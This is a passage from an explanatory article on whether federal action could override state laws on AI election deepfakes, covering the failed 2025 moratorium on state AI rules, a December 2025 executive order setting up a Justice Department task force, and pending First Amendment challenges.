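Congress could make these cases unnecessary by overriding the state laws, but it had not done so by early December 2026. The closest attempt was the ten-year freeze on state AI rules in the 2025 budget bill. The version that passed the House covered state laws regulating AI models and systems, except for provisions that carry criminal penalties. Texas's criminal ban would probably have stayed in force, but civil disclosure rules such as Colorado's would have been at risk. States could have argued that a rule about campaign ads regulates advertisers, not AI systems. No court had to decide that question because the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze in July 2025.

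In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and he called for draft legislation to override them. The order's list of subjects that the legislation should leave to the states includes child safety and state governments' own use of AI, but not elections.

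The order could therefore apply to election deepfake laws, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. The task force would have to win in court, probably with the same First Amendment arguments that Kohls and the Babylon Bee have used. No suit by the federal government against an election deepfake law was known by early December, and AI Challenge Watch classifies the Montana case as a private challenge.
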